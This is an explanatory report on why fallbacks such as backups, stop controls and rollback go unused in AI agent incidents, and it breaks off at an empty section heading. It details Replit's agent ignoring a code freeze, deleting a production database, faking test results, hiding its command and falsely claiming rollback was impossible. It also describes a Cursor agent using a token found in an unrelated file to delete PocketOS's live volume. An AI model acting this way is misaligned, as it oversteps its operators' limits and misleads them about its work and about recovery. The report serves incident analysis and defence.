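# Why backups, stop controls and rollback go unused in AI agent incidents

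## What counts as an unused fallback, and how common it is

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in files, accounts or other systems over several steps towards a goal a person has set. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits a program, runs commands and checks the results, often without asking for approval. Agents sometimes do damage, such as deleting a database, a folder of photographs or most of an inbox. The systems they work in usually have some fallback, meaning any prepared way to stop, reverse or replace what a system is doing. In a number of incidents, a working fallback existed but people found it late or not at all.

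The problem is older than AI. Pilots, surgical teams, share traders and engineers who run large computer services have all left fallbacks unused in emergencies, and much of the research on why comes from those fields. Attempts to count the AI cases are recent. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), reviews about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI and records whether anything stopped the system. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026), classifies 695 incidents by what went wrong between the agent and the people around it.

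### Kinds of fallback

A stop control, or kill switch, halts a system whether or not the system cooperates. Typing "stop" into a chat window does not qualify, because the word is just another input for the model to process. Perez explains that a real stop control is possible because a language model only produces output, and an ordinary program turns that output into actions. Revoking the program's password, closing its account or cutting its connection will therefore halt the agent whatever the model produces.

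Stopping an agent doesn't undo the damage it has done. Rollback deals with the damage by returning a system or its data to an earlier state, which a backup or checkpoint can provide. A backup is a separate copy of data from which people can restore the original. A checkpoint is a saved state that software usually makes automatically during the work. Soft delete hides data at once but destroys it only after a waiting period. Manual working means that people do the job themselves while the system is off.

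Runbooks and triggers help people use fallbacks but are not fallbacks themselves. A runbook is a set of written steps for operators to follow in a given kind of incident. A trigger is an observable condition, agreed beforehand, at which operators are to use a fallback, so that nobody has to debate the decision during the emergency.

### Six conditions for use

People use a fallback only when six things are true of it at the same time. Each can fail while the other five hold.

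1. It works. Staff at an Australian telecoms company tried to stop a bot that was sending out field technicians by mistake, and the bot went on sending them, according to Wang and colleagues.
2. People know about it. Washington's transit authority kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators for fear of pranksters, Perez writes, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.
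3. Someone recognises the need for it. The website-building agent Lovable wrote a login check with its logic reversed, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw before anyone saw a reason to revert it.
4. It is within reach. A German man could not silence his Alexa speaker from his phone when it began playing music at full volume at 2 am, and the noise ended when police entered the flat and unplugged it.
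5. The person who sees the problem has the authority to use it. In American process plants, federal law gives emergency shutdown to "qualified operators", while the worker who notices the danger first may have only the right to refuse dangerous work.
6. It costs less than carrying on, or at least appears to. Pilots whose approach to the runway is unstable are supposed to break off and climb away, but most land anyway, with the runway already in front of them.

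Psychologists and safety researchers have named some of the ways these conditions fail. Practice builds procedural memory, the memory for how to do something, and disuse weakens it, so a person may know that a fallback exists but no longer be able to carry it out quickly. Mode confusion means believing that a system is in one operating mode when it is in another, which can keep a person from noticing that a fallback is needed. Plan continuation bias, the tendency to carry on with a plan after circumstances have made another course better, distorts how a person weighs the downsides of continuing against those of using the fallback.

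### Unused, or not there to use

A fallback counts as unused if it would have worked in the time available but people didn't use it or used it late. This excludes fallbacks that were missing, broken, destroyed by the agent, or too slow to help. The distinction affects the remedy, because a company with no backup needs to make one, but a company that overlooked a good backup may overlook a second one too.

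Press coverage often blurs these categories, as it did in the best-known case of autumn 2026. On October 14 the Swedish news site Omni reported that an AI agent had wiped a finished season of the reality series *The Challenge* from a server, a month before the premiere (Örn 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The report summarised anonymous sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said that the production company had let the agent in. The broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed only a technical breakdown. A day later Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the accusation in its headline, although the article also gave TV4's finding that the cause was "the human factor". TV4's investigation found no AI involvement, as Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, and its programme director blamed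 a failed backup. On that account the case is a broken fallback rather than an agent incident. The raw footage survived, and the producers are using it to recut the season for 2027.

The Supabase deletion of July 2026 did involve an agent, and the developer used the fallback. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) relies on the developer's Reddit post about the incident. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website, hosted on Supabase. The agent ran a command from Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, and named the live database as the "shadow" copy. Prisma empties its shadow copy before rebuilding it, so the command wiped all 22 tables. The agent then reported that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer restored most of the content from backups and data held elsewhere, but still had to rebuild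 parts of the site.

In 2025, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing the cache of a single project, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Wang and colleagues class this as a destroyed recovery path, though strictly the agent's command bypassed the recycle bin rather than destroying it. The user had not overlooked any fallback. In a 2026 case from the same study, there was no fallback. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and, when asked to undo this, reported that it could not restore the place.

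The label "unused" applies to individual fallbacks rather than whole incidents. When a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database in about nine seconds in April 2026, no person could have reached a stop control in time, but the backups have to be assessed separately. In the Replit deletion of July 2025, the agent wrongly stated that rollback was impossible, and people turned to it late.

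### How often a stop was available

Perez used the May 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The snapshot held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. For each incident, both models read the database's summary and up to eight news reports, and independently judged whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where they disagreed, Perez decided the case personally or applied rules set before the final count.

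Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213. In 972 of them, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Companies, infrastructure providers, regulators and courts were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops, and technical cutoffs inside the system for the other 32. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent, because nobody had the legal or institutional power to impose one (506 incidents) or the technology was missing (126). Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible in principle.

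The 340 is the closest published figure to a count of unused fallbacks, and it is probably too high. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models agreed on feasibility in only about 60% of incidents. Many of the disagreements were over whether a stop was available or merely possible when a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. The models split on this in 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents, and Perez classified the stop as available when no other rule settled the matter. Both models had independently chosen "possible but absent" in 469 of the incidents that ended up under that heading. Subtracting the 273 and the 469 from 972 leaves roughly 230 incidents, or 24% instead of 35%, in which both models seem to have classified a stop as available but unused.

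Agreement between the models does not guarantee that the coding is correct. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder and higher-stakes incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

Perez counts a court order or the withdrawal of a product as a stop, but excludes anything that happens after the harm is complete. Restoring a database from a backup would not qualify, so the Supabase deletion would presumably be counted as an incident with no stop, even though its developer recovered most of the data. The count is therefore relevant to stop controls but provides little information about backups and rollback.

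Perez classed only 120 of the 1,213 incidents as agentic, a category that includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and 81 of those 120 concerned physical harm. In 35 of the agentic incidents, a stop was possible but absent. Thirty of those 35 lacked the technology for one, and only six of the 30 involved software agents.

About 38 of the 120 agentic incidents ended in a stop. Of the remaining 82 or so, 35 had no stop to use, and about 47 (57%) had one that nobody used. The share for the corpus as a whole was 35%. The numbers are small, and Perez warns that the models agreed less often on a system's autonomy than on what had stopped it. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that agents cause damage mainly because there is no way to stop them.

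### What people lacked when agents failed

Wang and colleagues started instead with what the people involved could see, stop or undo. They combined two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, as of June 2026. They searched by product name, by an "agentic" tag and for the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked each candidate against its source reports and kept 695. Two of the researchers described in their own words what had broken down in 200 incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds until they had twelve failure modes. As a test, the two then independently coded 139 incidents and agreed well (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the modes).

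Four of the twelve modes directly concern fallbacks. In the table, "high autonomy" means that the agent took the lead while a person delegated, approved or watched, and "low autonomy" means that a person took part in each step.

| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | People could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
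| No timely intervention | People could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | People tried to stop the agent or hand over to a human, and did not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | People could not undo the action, correct the result or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

One incident can fall under several modes, so the rows do not add up to a total. They also do not count unused fallbacks, because in all four modes the fallback was missing, ineffective or too late. None of the twelve modes is specifically for working fallbacks that people did not use. The closest is a fifth mode, "failure goes undetected", with 152 incidents. In these, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people, so a fallback could have been available without anyone seeing a need for it.

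According to the second row, a highly autonomous agent often finishes before anyone can intervene. This seems to contradict Perez's data, in which a stop was often available across the 47 agentic incidents. Different timescales probably explain part of the discrepancy. Perez counts it as a stop when a carmaker suspends a test programme or a regulator suspends a permit, which can happen over days or weeks. Wang and colleagues looked at the interval within a single task, which may last seconds. For a software agent that deletes files, the shorter interval matters. After it has passed, only backups, soft delete and rollback are left, and they work only if the deletion didn't also remove whatever the recovery depends on.

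### Why there is no rate for deployed agents

Calculating a rate requires the number of tasks that agents carry out, or at least the number that go wrong, and an incident database contains neither. Wang and colleagues say that their counts describe the documented record, not how common any failure is in use. That record is also incomplete. They compared the incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from one repository and 16 from the other, and found only six in both. Two thirds of their corpus is low-autonomy material, including conversations with chatbots and voice assistants.

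The larger distortion comes from recoveries that nobody reports. When an engineer notices a bad deletion and restores last night's copy, there is no news story. The Supabase case is public because its developer chose to post about it. Perez likewise notes that a stop that quietly averts harm is less likely to enter the database. Successful fallbacks are therefore scarce in the record, and any failure rate calculated from it will be too high.

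Records can also undercount unused fallbacks, by an unknown amount. A backup that nobody finds is recorded as no backup, and early reports tend to describe a loss as final. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) carried Aftonbladet's statement that the Swedish project could not be restored, before TV4 explained that the raw footage was intact. Neither of the repositories that Wang and colleagues used has a field for whether anyone could have undone the outcome, or for how many actions the agent took after the last human input.

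## Replit, July 2025: an agent said the rollback did not exist

In July 2025 a coding agent wiped the database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building, then told him that Replit's rollback could not restore it. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run subscription software businesses. He was posting about the project daily, so the episode is unusually well documented.

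### The freeze, the deletion and the recovery

Lemkin was using Replit, a browser-based platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes and deploys it ("vibe coding"). *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) notes that Lemkin said he was not a coder. He started around July 10 and expected a release candidate in 30 days. According to The Stack, the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. After a week, Lemkin had spent over $600 on top of his subscription and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The agent had also been inventing data, faking test results and overwriting parts of the app.

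He responded by declaring a freeze. The project's instruction file included directions for the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven further warnings in capital letters. Nothing in the platform enforced the freeze, so the agent could override it.

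Late on July 17 or early on July 18, Lemkin found the database empty. It had held the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. The agent first said that something had cleared the data since his last login. When he pressed it, it said it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces the agent's explanation: its queries had come back empty, it had "panicked", and it had thought the command was safe because the database tool Drizzle reported no changes.

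That explanation is odd, because if the queries were already coming back empty, something may have gone wrong before the command ran. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did confirm that an agent doing development work had deleted data from the production database, which holds an app's live data.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's built-in rollback did not cover databases. He seems to have believed this at first, since Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying there was "No ability to rollback". Then he ran the rollback and recovered the data. His posts and SaaStr's article don't explain why he tried it.

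### How long he believed the agent

Lemkin probably recovered the data less than a day after the deletion. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts about the deletion and the successful rollback, both dated July 18. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* embeds another post from that date, in which he was back at work and being "much more careful with rollback points". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) dates the rollback post to July 19, and 80 Level also puts the recovery on the day after the deletion. Time zones could account for the difference, but none of these accounts gives the hours.

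Some of the press still believed the agent after the recovery. On July 23, days later, Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) said that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

The delay did Lemkin little harm, but a longer one could have done much more. Replit's database supplier typically kept seven days of history, so if he had believed the agent for two weeks, a rollback would no longer have been possible. Rebuilding the app in the meantime would also have made a rollback less attractive, because a rollback discards all work done after the chosen checkpoint.

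### What Replit had published about rollback

The rollback feature was public and about two months old. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for the database supplier Neon, described it on May 21, 2025. Each checkpoint recorded the state of the database along with the code. To restore one, Replit asked Neon for a branch of the database as it stood at the checkpoint and replaced the current version with it. Soto gave deleted data as an example of damage that restoring the code alone would not repair.

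Replit's quick-start guide, as quoted by The Stack, also said that a rollback reverts "any database changes" made after the checkpoint, along with edits and the conversation with the agent. The guide described this as a rollback of the "development environment", so someone who had lost live data might have worried that it would not help. But Replit apps then used a single database for both testing and live customers, according to SaaStr. This let the agent reach the live data, and is probably also why an ordinary checkpoint rollback could restore it.

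Rollback had been more limited before. In an undated thread on Replit's forum, *Double-edged sword*, a user complained that starting a new chat with the agent cut off access to the previous chat's rollback points. A reply confirmed that rollback was "limited by session" and promised improvements. Even under that older system, a rollback covered both the code and the database.

The Stack concluded that Lemkin had failed to read the manual. This criticism is partly fair, because a search of the documentation would have shown that the agent was wrong. But Replit was selling the product, under the slogan "The safest place for vibe coding", to people with no coding skills who used the agent for nearly everything. Lemkin evidently knew that a rollback feature existed, because the agent's false statement was about that feature, but he had no reason to think it would work on a database.

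### Why the agent could be wrong and sound certain

Lemkin relied on the agent that had wiped the database to tell him whether anyone could restore it. A language model bases its answers on its training, the conversation and anything it looks up. Neon stored the saved versions of the database and Replit's software handled the restoring, so the agent might not have found any sign of them in the project's files or the emptied database. Masad said the agent had no access to the relevant internal documentation. Wiping a database that has no backup is usually permanent, so "impossible" was a plausible answer for a model to produce. Lemkin could not tell from the answer itself whether the agent had checked it.

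Torsten Volk, an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, said, "The model does not know what it doesn't know".

The tone of the conversation may have contributed to the agent's claim that the rollback did not exist. Lemkin had the agent score the severity of its actions (it gave itself 95 out of 100) and write an apology letter. Goedecke argues in *Do not yell at the language model* that forcing a model to admit its mistakes is a bad idea. Dwelling on how severe the damage was could plausibly make a model more likely to say that recovery is impossible. This is a guess about the Replit incident, because Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of messages.

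Access to documentation would not fix every case. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes an incident from about the same time in which a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and the moves destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked the agent to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed. Documentation could not have corrected this error because the agent was wrong about what it had done. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need to depend on systems outside the agent.

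### Did the agent lie?

Lemkin asked why Replit had "lied" and why it did not know how its own feature worked. Lying about the rollback would have required the agent to have the correct information and state the opposite.

The suspicion is reasonable given the agent's record that week. It had covered up bugs with made-up data and reports, and its first message about the empty database left out the command it had run. SaaStr's article calls this an attempt at concealment.

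The rollback claim doesn't fit that pattern well. The agent admitted to the deletion, and saying that the data was gone for good only made the admission worse, so it is hard to see what the claim would have concealed. The missing documentation also suggests that the agent didn't know a rollback was possible. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis told IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had "hallucinated", meaning it had made a false statement without any basis. Replit has an interest in that reading, and SaaStr, which also blames missing documentation, may be repeating Masad. Still, ignorance is the more likely explanation for this one statement, because it doesn't assume hidden knowledge and there is no direct evidence that the agent had the correct information, though it does not excuse the faked test results.

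The answer makes little difference to the person trying to recover data. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent instead of relying on it.

### What Replit changed

On July 20, Masad publicly called the deletion "unacceptable". He said that Replit had begun separating development and production databases over the weekend, and he promised a refund and a postmortem. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a new arrangement in which changes go to the development database and developers move them into production themselves. According to SaaStr, the agent can reach only the development side by default. This separation does more than the other changes to prevent a repeat, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

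Other changes dealt with the false answer. According to Replit's release notes for the week, *August 1, 2025* (2025), the agent gained access to the company's full documentation, and a new database pane made it easier to tell development from production. The next week's notes, *August 8, 2025* (2025), list automatic suggestions for when to roll back. Those suggestions may matter more than the documentation, since they can alert a user who hasn't thought to ask about rollback. Purvis said that making the agent search the documentation had fixed the problem, but gave IT Brew no figures on how often the agent now answers correctly.

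On September 5, Replit (2025) introduced the planning mode, which lets users discuss and plan work before the agent builds anything. Replit's help page *Plan Mode* says that this leaves an app's code and data unchanged. Lemkin welcomed the idea but doubted that it would amount to a real code freeze. Another help page, *Plan vs build mode*, now says that no separate mode is needed and advises users to state explicitly if they want a plan without implementation. If only that request stops the agent from building, it has the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze.

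### What Replit's recovery tools offer now

By December 2026 Replit offered three ways back, which Replit's *Data recovery* sets out.

| Method | What it restores | How far back |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Code, development database and the agent's memory | Any checkpoint the agent created |
| Point-in-time recovery | Production database, to any second | 7 days by default. Every plan can choose from 6 hours to 7 days, or turn it off. Pro, Teams and Enterprise can choose 28 days |
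| Daily backups, which the user must turn on | Production database, one full copy a day | Core: 7 days. Pro, Teams and Enterprise: 7, 14 or 28 days |

Anyone with edit access to a personal app can restore its database, but in a shared workspace, members with read-only access cannot, even if they notice the damage first.

This is much better protection than Lemkin had, but it is also easier to misunderstand. Checkpoint rollback, the feature that saved his data, now never changes the production database. A user who lost live data today and used it would get none of that data back, and might conclude that the data was gone. The control for restoring production data is in the database tool, under the production database's advanced settings. For part of 2026, a rollback also left the development database unchanged unless the user selected "Database" under additional options, according to Replit's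 *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

Customers can also be wrong about the time limits. An earlier version of Replit's recovery page listed 28 days of production history for Pro and Teams. The default is now seven days, so a customer who remembers the old figure may find that the history has expired. Extending the window afterwards does not bring it back.

### Checking a claim about recovery

If an agent reports that recovery is impossible, someone should check on the platform itself before giving up or starting to rebuild. Replit users can now do this easily by picking a time before the deletion and browsing the production database as it stood then, without changing any live data. If the missing rows are there, a restore can bring them back.

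Checking the history viewer before a point-in-time restore is safer than guessing which moment to restore, because afterwards the user can go further back but not forward. The viewer does not work for every database, and changing the database credentials can hide older records from it. If the viewer is empty or fails, it is worth checking the daily backups and contacting Replit's support, who may have access to copies the user cannot see.

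## PocketOS, April 2026: the backup that the dashboard did not show

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, could find no copy less than three months old and spent the weekend helping customers reconstruct their bookings. PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, had a newer copy the whole time. It restored the data on Sunday, about half an hour after its chief executive contacted Crane.

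Only Railway's staff could see or restore the newer copy, so Crane had no rollback to try, whereas Lemkin could have tried Replit's at any moment.

### From Friday afternoon to Sunday

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it came across login details that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway stores a database. To do so, it used an API token, a password that lets a program give Railway instructions, which it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the production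 data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". When Crane published his account on Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data.

By then PocketOS was running on the three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had joined since the backup were missing from the database, but Stripe, the payment processor, was still billing them. Crane expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

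On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. In *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, an ABC News report (Leib, 2026), both men say the restore took 30 minutes from the time they connected.

In his post of April 25, Crane dated the deletion to "yesterday afternoon", and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives April 24, but many reports use the date of the post. Thirty hours had passed when he wrote it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives that figure as the length of the outage, but also reports that the recovery took two days.

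Two days is about right for the time between the deletion and Crane's recovery announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) shows the announcement dated April 27, probably because the timestamp comes from a time zone ahead of the United States. If so, Crane posted it in the late afternoon or evening of Sunday, April 26, roughly 50 hours after the deletion. The restore itself took about 1% of that time.

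### Why nobody at PocketOS could see the newer copy

Railway keeps two kinds of backup, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's post about the incident. Customers can switch on volume backups, which Railway makes on a schedule and lists in the dashboard. Railway also makes "disaster backups" of every customer's data and stores them off site, in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre. Customers have no control over these.

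Several things then combined to hide the way back.

1. The agent bypassed the undo period. The dashboard soft-deletes volumes and offers an undo button for 48 hours. The agent sent its command through an older part of Railway's programming interface, which had no such delay.
2. The deletion cascaded, meaning that it also removed the records that depended on the volume. Abdelwahab writes that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. The dashboard presumably builds its list of backups from those records, so the list would be empty whether or not the backup data still existed.
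3. The documentation supported the wrong conclusion. Railway's *Backups* page warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and leaves out the disaster backups. Crane quoted the warning in his post and reasonably took it to mean that his recent backups were gone.
4. Railway's support gave customers the same impression. On April 14, ten days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer who had overwritten a volume asked whether Railway had any copy of its own. The support bot's reply, in the thread *Volume accidentally overwritten* (2026), was that Railway had no "infrastructure-level snapshots" beyond the backups customers set up themselves.

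If Abdelwahab's description of the disaster backups is correct, the bot's answer was false. The Replit agent made a similar mistake, but this one came from the company that held the backups.

None of this explains why Railway's staff took two days. Crane suspected that either the data was gone and Railway was working out how to tell him, or Railway had no recovery process and was rushing to create one. The 30-minute restore makes both unlikely. Perhaps the employees who first handled the case didn't know they could use the disaster backups, or needed Cooper's approval. But Cooper had already replied to Crane on X before Saturday's post, so it is unclear why the two didn't connect properly until Sunday.

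It is also unclear which copy Railway restored. Abdelwahab describes the disaster backups and reports the recovery, but never says that the recovery used them. Cooper's statement to ABC mentions both kinds of backup. The data may have come from off-site storage, or from PocketOS's own volume backups if their contents still existed after their records were gone. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all its data back, but PC Gamer's *Here we go again* describes the restored copy only as "a more recent backup", so a small amount of data from just before the deletion may be missing.

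By the definition used here, the backup was a fallback that people used late. It worked, and Crane recognised within minutes that he needed a backup, but he did not know this one existed and could not have reached it if he had. If PocketOS had kept a recent export of the database with another company, neither problem would have mattered, but apparently it had not. Crane has accepted blame only for keeping a production key on a company computer.

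### What Railway changed

Railway closed the gap that the agent had used. It now delays deletions made through the API by 48 hours, as it does for those made in the dashboard. A Railway employee confirmed this to customers in the thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Railway also delays deleting the backups, so they should no longer disappear from view along with the volume.

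Railway promised to review its tokens. Crane had complained that every token gave access to everything. Abdelwahab disputes this, writing that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the right choice obvious.

In May, Railway opened point-in-time recovery to early users (Railway, *Changelog #0290*, 2026). The feature continuously logs changes to a database run on Postgres, a widely used database program, and can recreate the database as it stood at any moment in roughly the past four weeks. Customers have to turn it on, and it can't restore the database to a time before they did.

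The 48-hour delay is an improvement, but it would have been tight for PocketOS. Starting on Friday afternoon, it would have ended on Sunday afternoon, around the time Crane heard from Cooper or a little before. Crane would have had an undo button, and Railway also emails the account owner a restoration link, but a small company with nobody checking over the weekend could miss both. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a Railway employee told a customer who had missed the deadline that the project could not be recovered and that Railway kept no snapshots after that point.

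The documentation has improved less. The *Backups* page still carries the warning Crane quoted and does not mention disaster backups. Railway's longer guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, tells customers that only exports stored elsewhere will survive if they delete a volume or project. That is sensible advice for planning, since Railway may not want customers to depend on copies it hasn't promised to restore. But it is misleading for someone whose database has just disappeared, because it omits the 48-hour undo.

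The two pages also disagree about what happens when a customer restores an old backup. According to the guide, this removes any newer backups. According to the *Backups* page, the newer ones remain on the previous volume, which Railway keeps. A customer who has restored the wrong backup would need to know which is true.

A successful restore on Railway can look like a failure. *PITR restore accepts public connections while still replaying WAL* (dsouvannavong, 2026), a customer's post from July 2026, describes two test restores with the new point-in-time feature. Each restored database began answering queries 8 to 13 minutes before it had finished loading, and the dashboard did not show that the restore was still running. In one database, the newest row was about 15 hours older than it should have been, and the customer's team was minutes away from declaring that the recovery had failed. Once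 loading finished, the row counts matched the original.

### The customer who asked for the same rescue

In early May 2026, about ten days after the PocketOS recovery, another Railway customer lost a production database. The customer, docrocket-mad, worked for a children's science education franchise in Atlantic Canada and described the loss in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The command in the title deletes a named group of tables and everything that depends on it. It erased bookings, customer details and financial records, and the dashboard listed no backups. The customer did not say whether a person or an agent had run the command.

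The customer posted a request for help about 20 minutes later. The first reply was that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had set up backups. The customer then cited Abdelwahab's post and asked Railway to check the disaster backups, as it had for PocketOS.

Railway refused, explaining in the thread that the PocketOS agent had deleted a volume, which is part of Railway's infrastructure, and that Railway keeps safeguards for such deletions. In the new case, the volume was intact and the database had carried out a valid command from its user, and Railway could not reverse individual commands inside a database.

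That distinction is real, but it doesn't fully address the customer's request for an older copy of the volume. A copy from the night before would have contained the missing tables no matter how they had disappeared. Railway's off-site copies may follow the live volume so closely that they had already lost the tables. Or Railway may have had a usable copy but reserved it for other kinds of failure. Abdelwahab's post does not give the age of the disaster backups or how long Railway keeps them, so customers cannot tell which explanation is right.

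Later refusals sound more like policy. On August 8, jguilhermesl (2026), in *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore*, reported giving Prisma the live database as its "shadow" copy, the same mistake as in the Supabase deletion. The support bot answered, "We don't recover data lost to user-initiated actions." Taken literally, that rule would also have excluded PocketOS, because the agent had used a valid token and Abdelwahab stresses that Railway's system treated the request like any other. In September, pernorrgren, in *Volume data loss*, asked for any snapshot, "even one not visible in my own dashboard". The bot refused again because the data had disappeared inside a healthy volume.

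Railway gives customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but no such period after a wipe. A customer who had replaced a volume learned this in *Production Data Loss* (2026). The table lists the recovery options in Railway's published guidance and support replies for each kind of loss.

| What happened | What can restore the data | Must the customer set it up first? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted a volume or project less than 48 hours ago | Undo in the dashboard, or the emailed link | No |
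| Someone deleted a volume or project more than 48 hours ago | An export stored elsewhere | Yes |
| Someone wiped a volume | An export stored elsewhere | Yes |
| Someone deleted tables or rows inside an intact volume | A volume backup, point-in-time recovery or an export | Yes |

An agent can cause every loss in the table. To cause the one in the bottom row, it needs only a connection to the database, not access to Railway's controls.

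docrocket-mad accepted the explanation and closed the thread. The customer had saved a copy of the database's files before restarting anything, and was trying to recover the tables from the change log in those files. In a parting comment, the customer wrote that the post about PocketOS had "arguably created the impression" that Railway protects against more than it does. The customer's own message supports this. It credited the post with saying that Railway had used disaster backups to rescue a company with no backups of its own, which Abdelwahab never wrote.

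### DataTalks.Club: a snapshot only Amazon could see

Two months before the PocketOS incident, Grigorev, the founder of an online school for data engineers, had a similar experience with Amazon's cloud service, AWS. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he confirms reports that AWS support found a snapshot he could not see.

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He managed its servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages. On the evening of February 26, 2026, he was using the coding agent Claude Code to add a second website to the same setup. The agent advised him to keep the two projects separate, but sharing one setup would save $5 to $10 a month.

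Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started building duplicates. He stopped Terraform and had the agent delete the duplicates, then fetched an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the one for the live platform. The agent then proposed deleting everything on Terraform's list in a single step. Grigorev thought the list contained only duplicates and let the agent go ahead. The platform went down at about 11 pm.

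He said in an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he was calm at first because AWS made a backup every night at 2 am. Then he found that the list of snapshots was empty. He hadn't known that deleting the database also deleted its automatic backups. The event log still showed that AWS had made the latest backup, but clicking on the entry led nowhere.

Grigorev could not open a technical support ticket on his existing plan, so around midnight he upgraded, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. About 40 minutes after he filed the ticket, support confirmed that AWS still had a snapshot. AWS finished restoring it at about 10 pm the next day, and it did not appear in his console until then. The restored data included all 1,943,200 rows of one table.

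Both customers were without their data for a day or more. Grigorev learned within about 90 minutes that a copy existed, then waited most of a day for AWS to restore it. Meanwhile, he rebuilt the servers and prepared an empty database for a possible restore. Crane waited about two days to learn whether Railway had a copy, and the restore took half an hour. During the wait, he and his customers worked on reconstructing three months of bookings that Railway already had.

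The event log may have helped Grigorev because it was evidence that a backup had existed and gave him something specific to ask about. His upgraded plan also included a promised one-hour response time for production emergencies. Crane had posted publicly on X but had no answer he could use to plan.

Grigorev told Rootly that AWS keeps backups on its side even after a customer deletes them. He does not rely on that now. He exports backups to separate storage that Terraform doesn't manage, and has turned on settings that block accidental deletion. Every night, an automated job builds a new database from the latest backup, runs a query to check that it works, and leaves it switched off. If he loses the live database again, he can start that copy himself without asking AWS to look for one.

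## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: stop messages, stop controls and mode confusion

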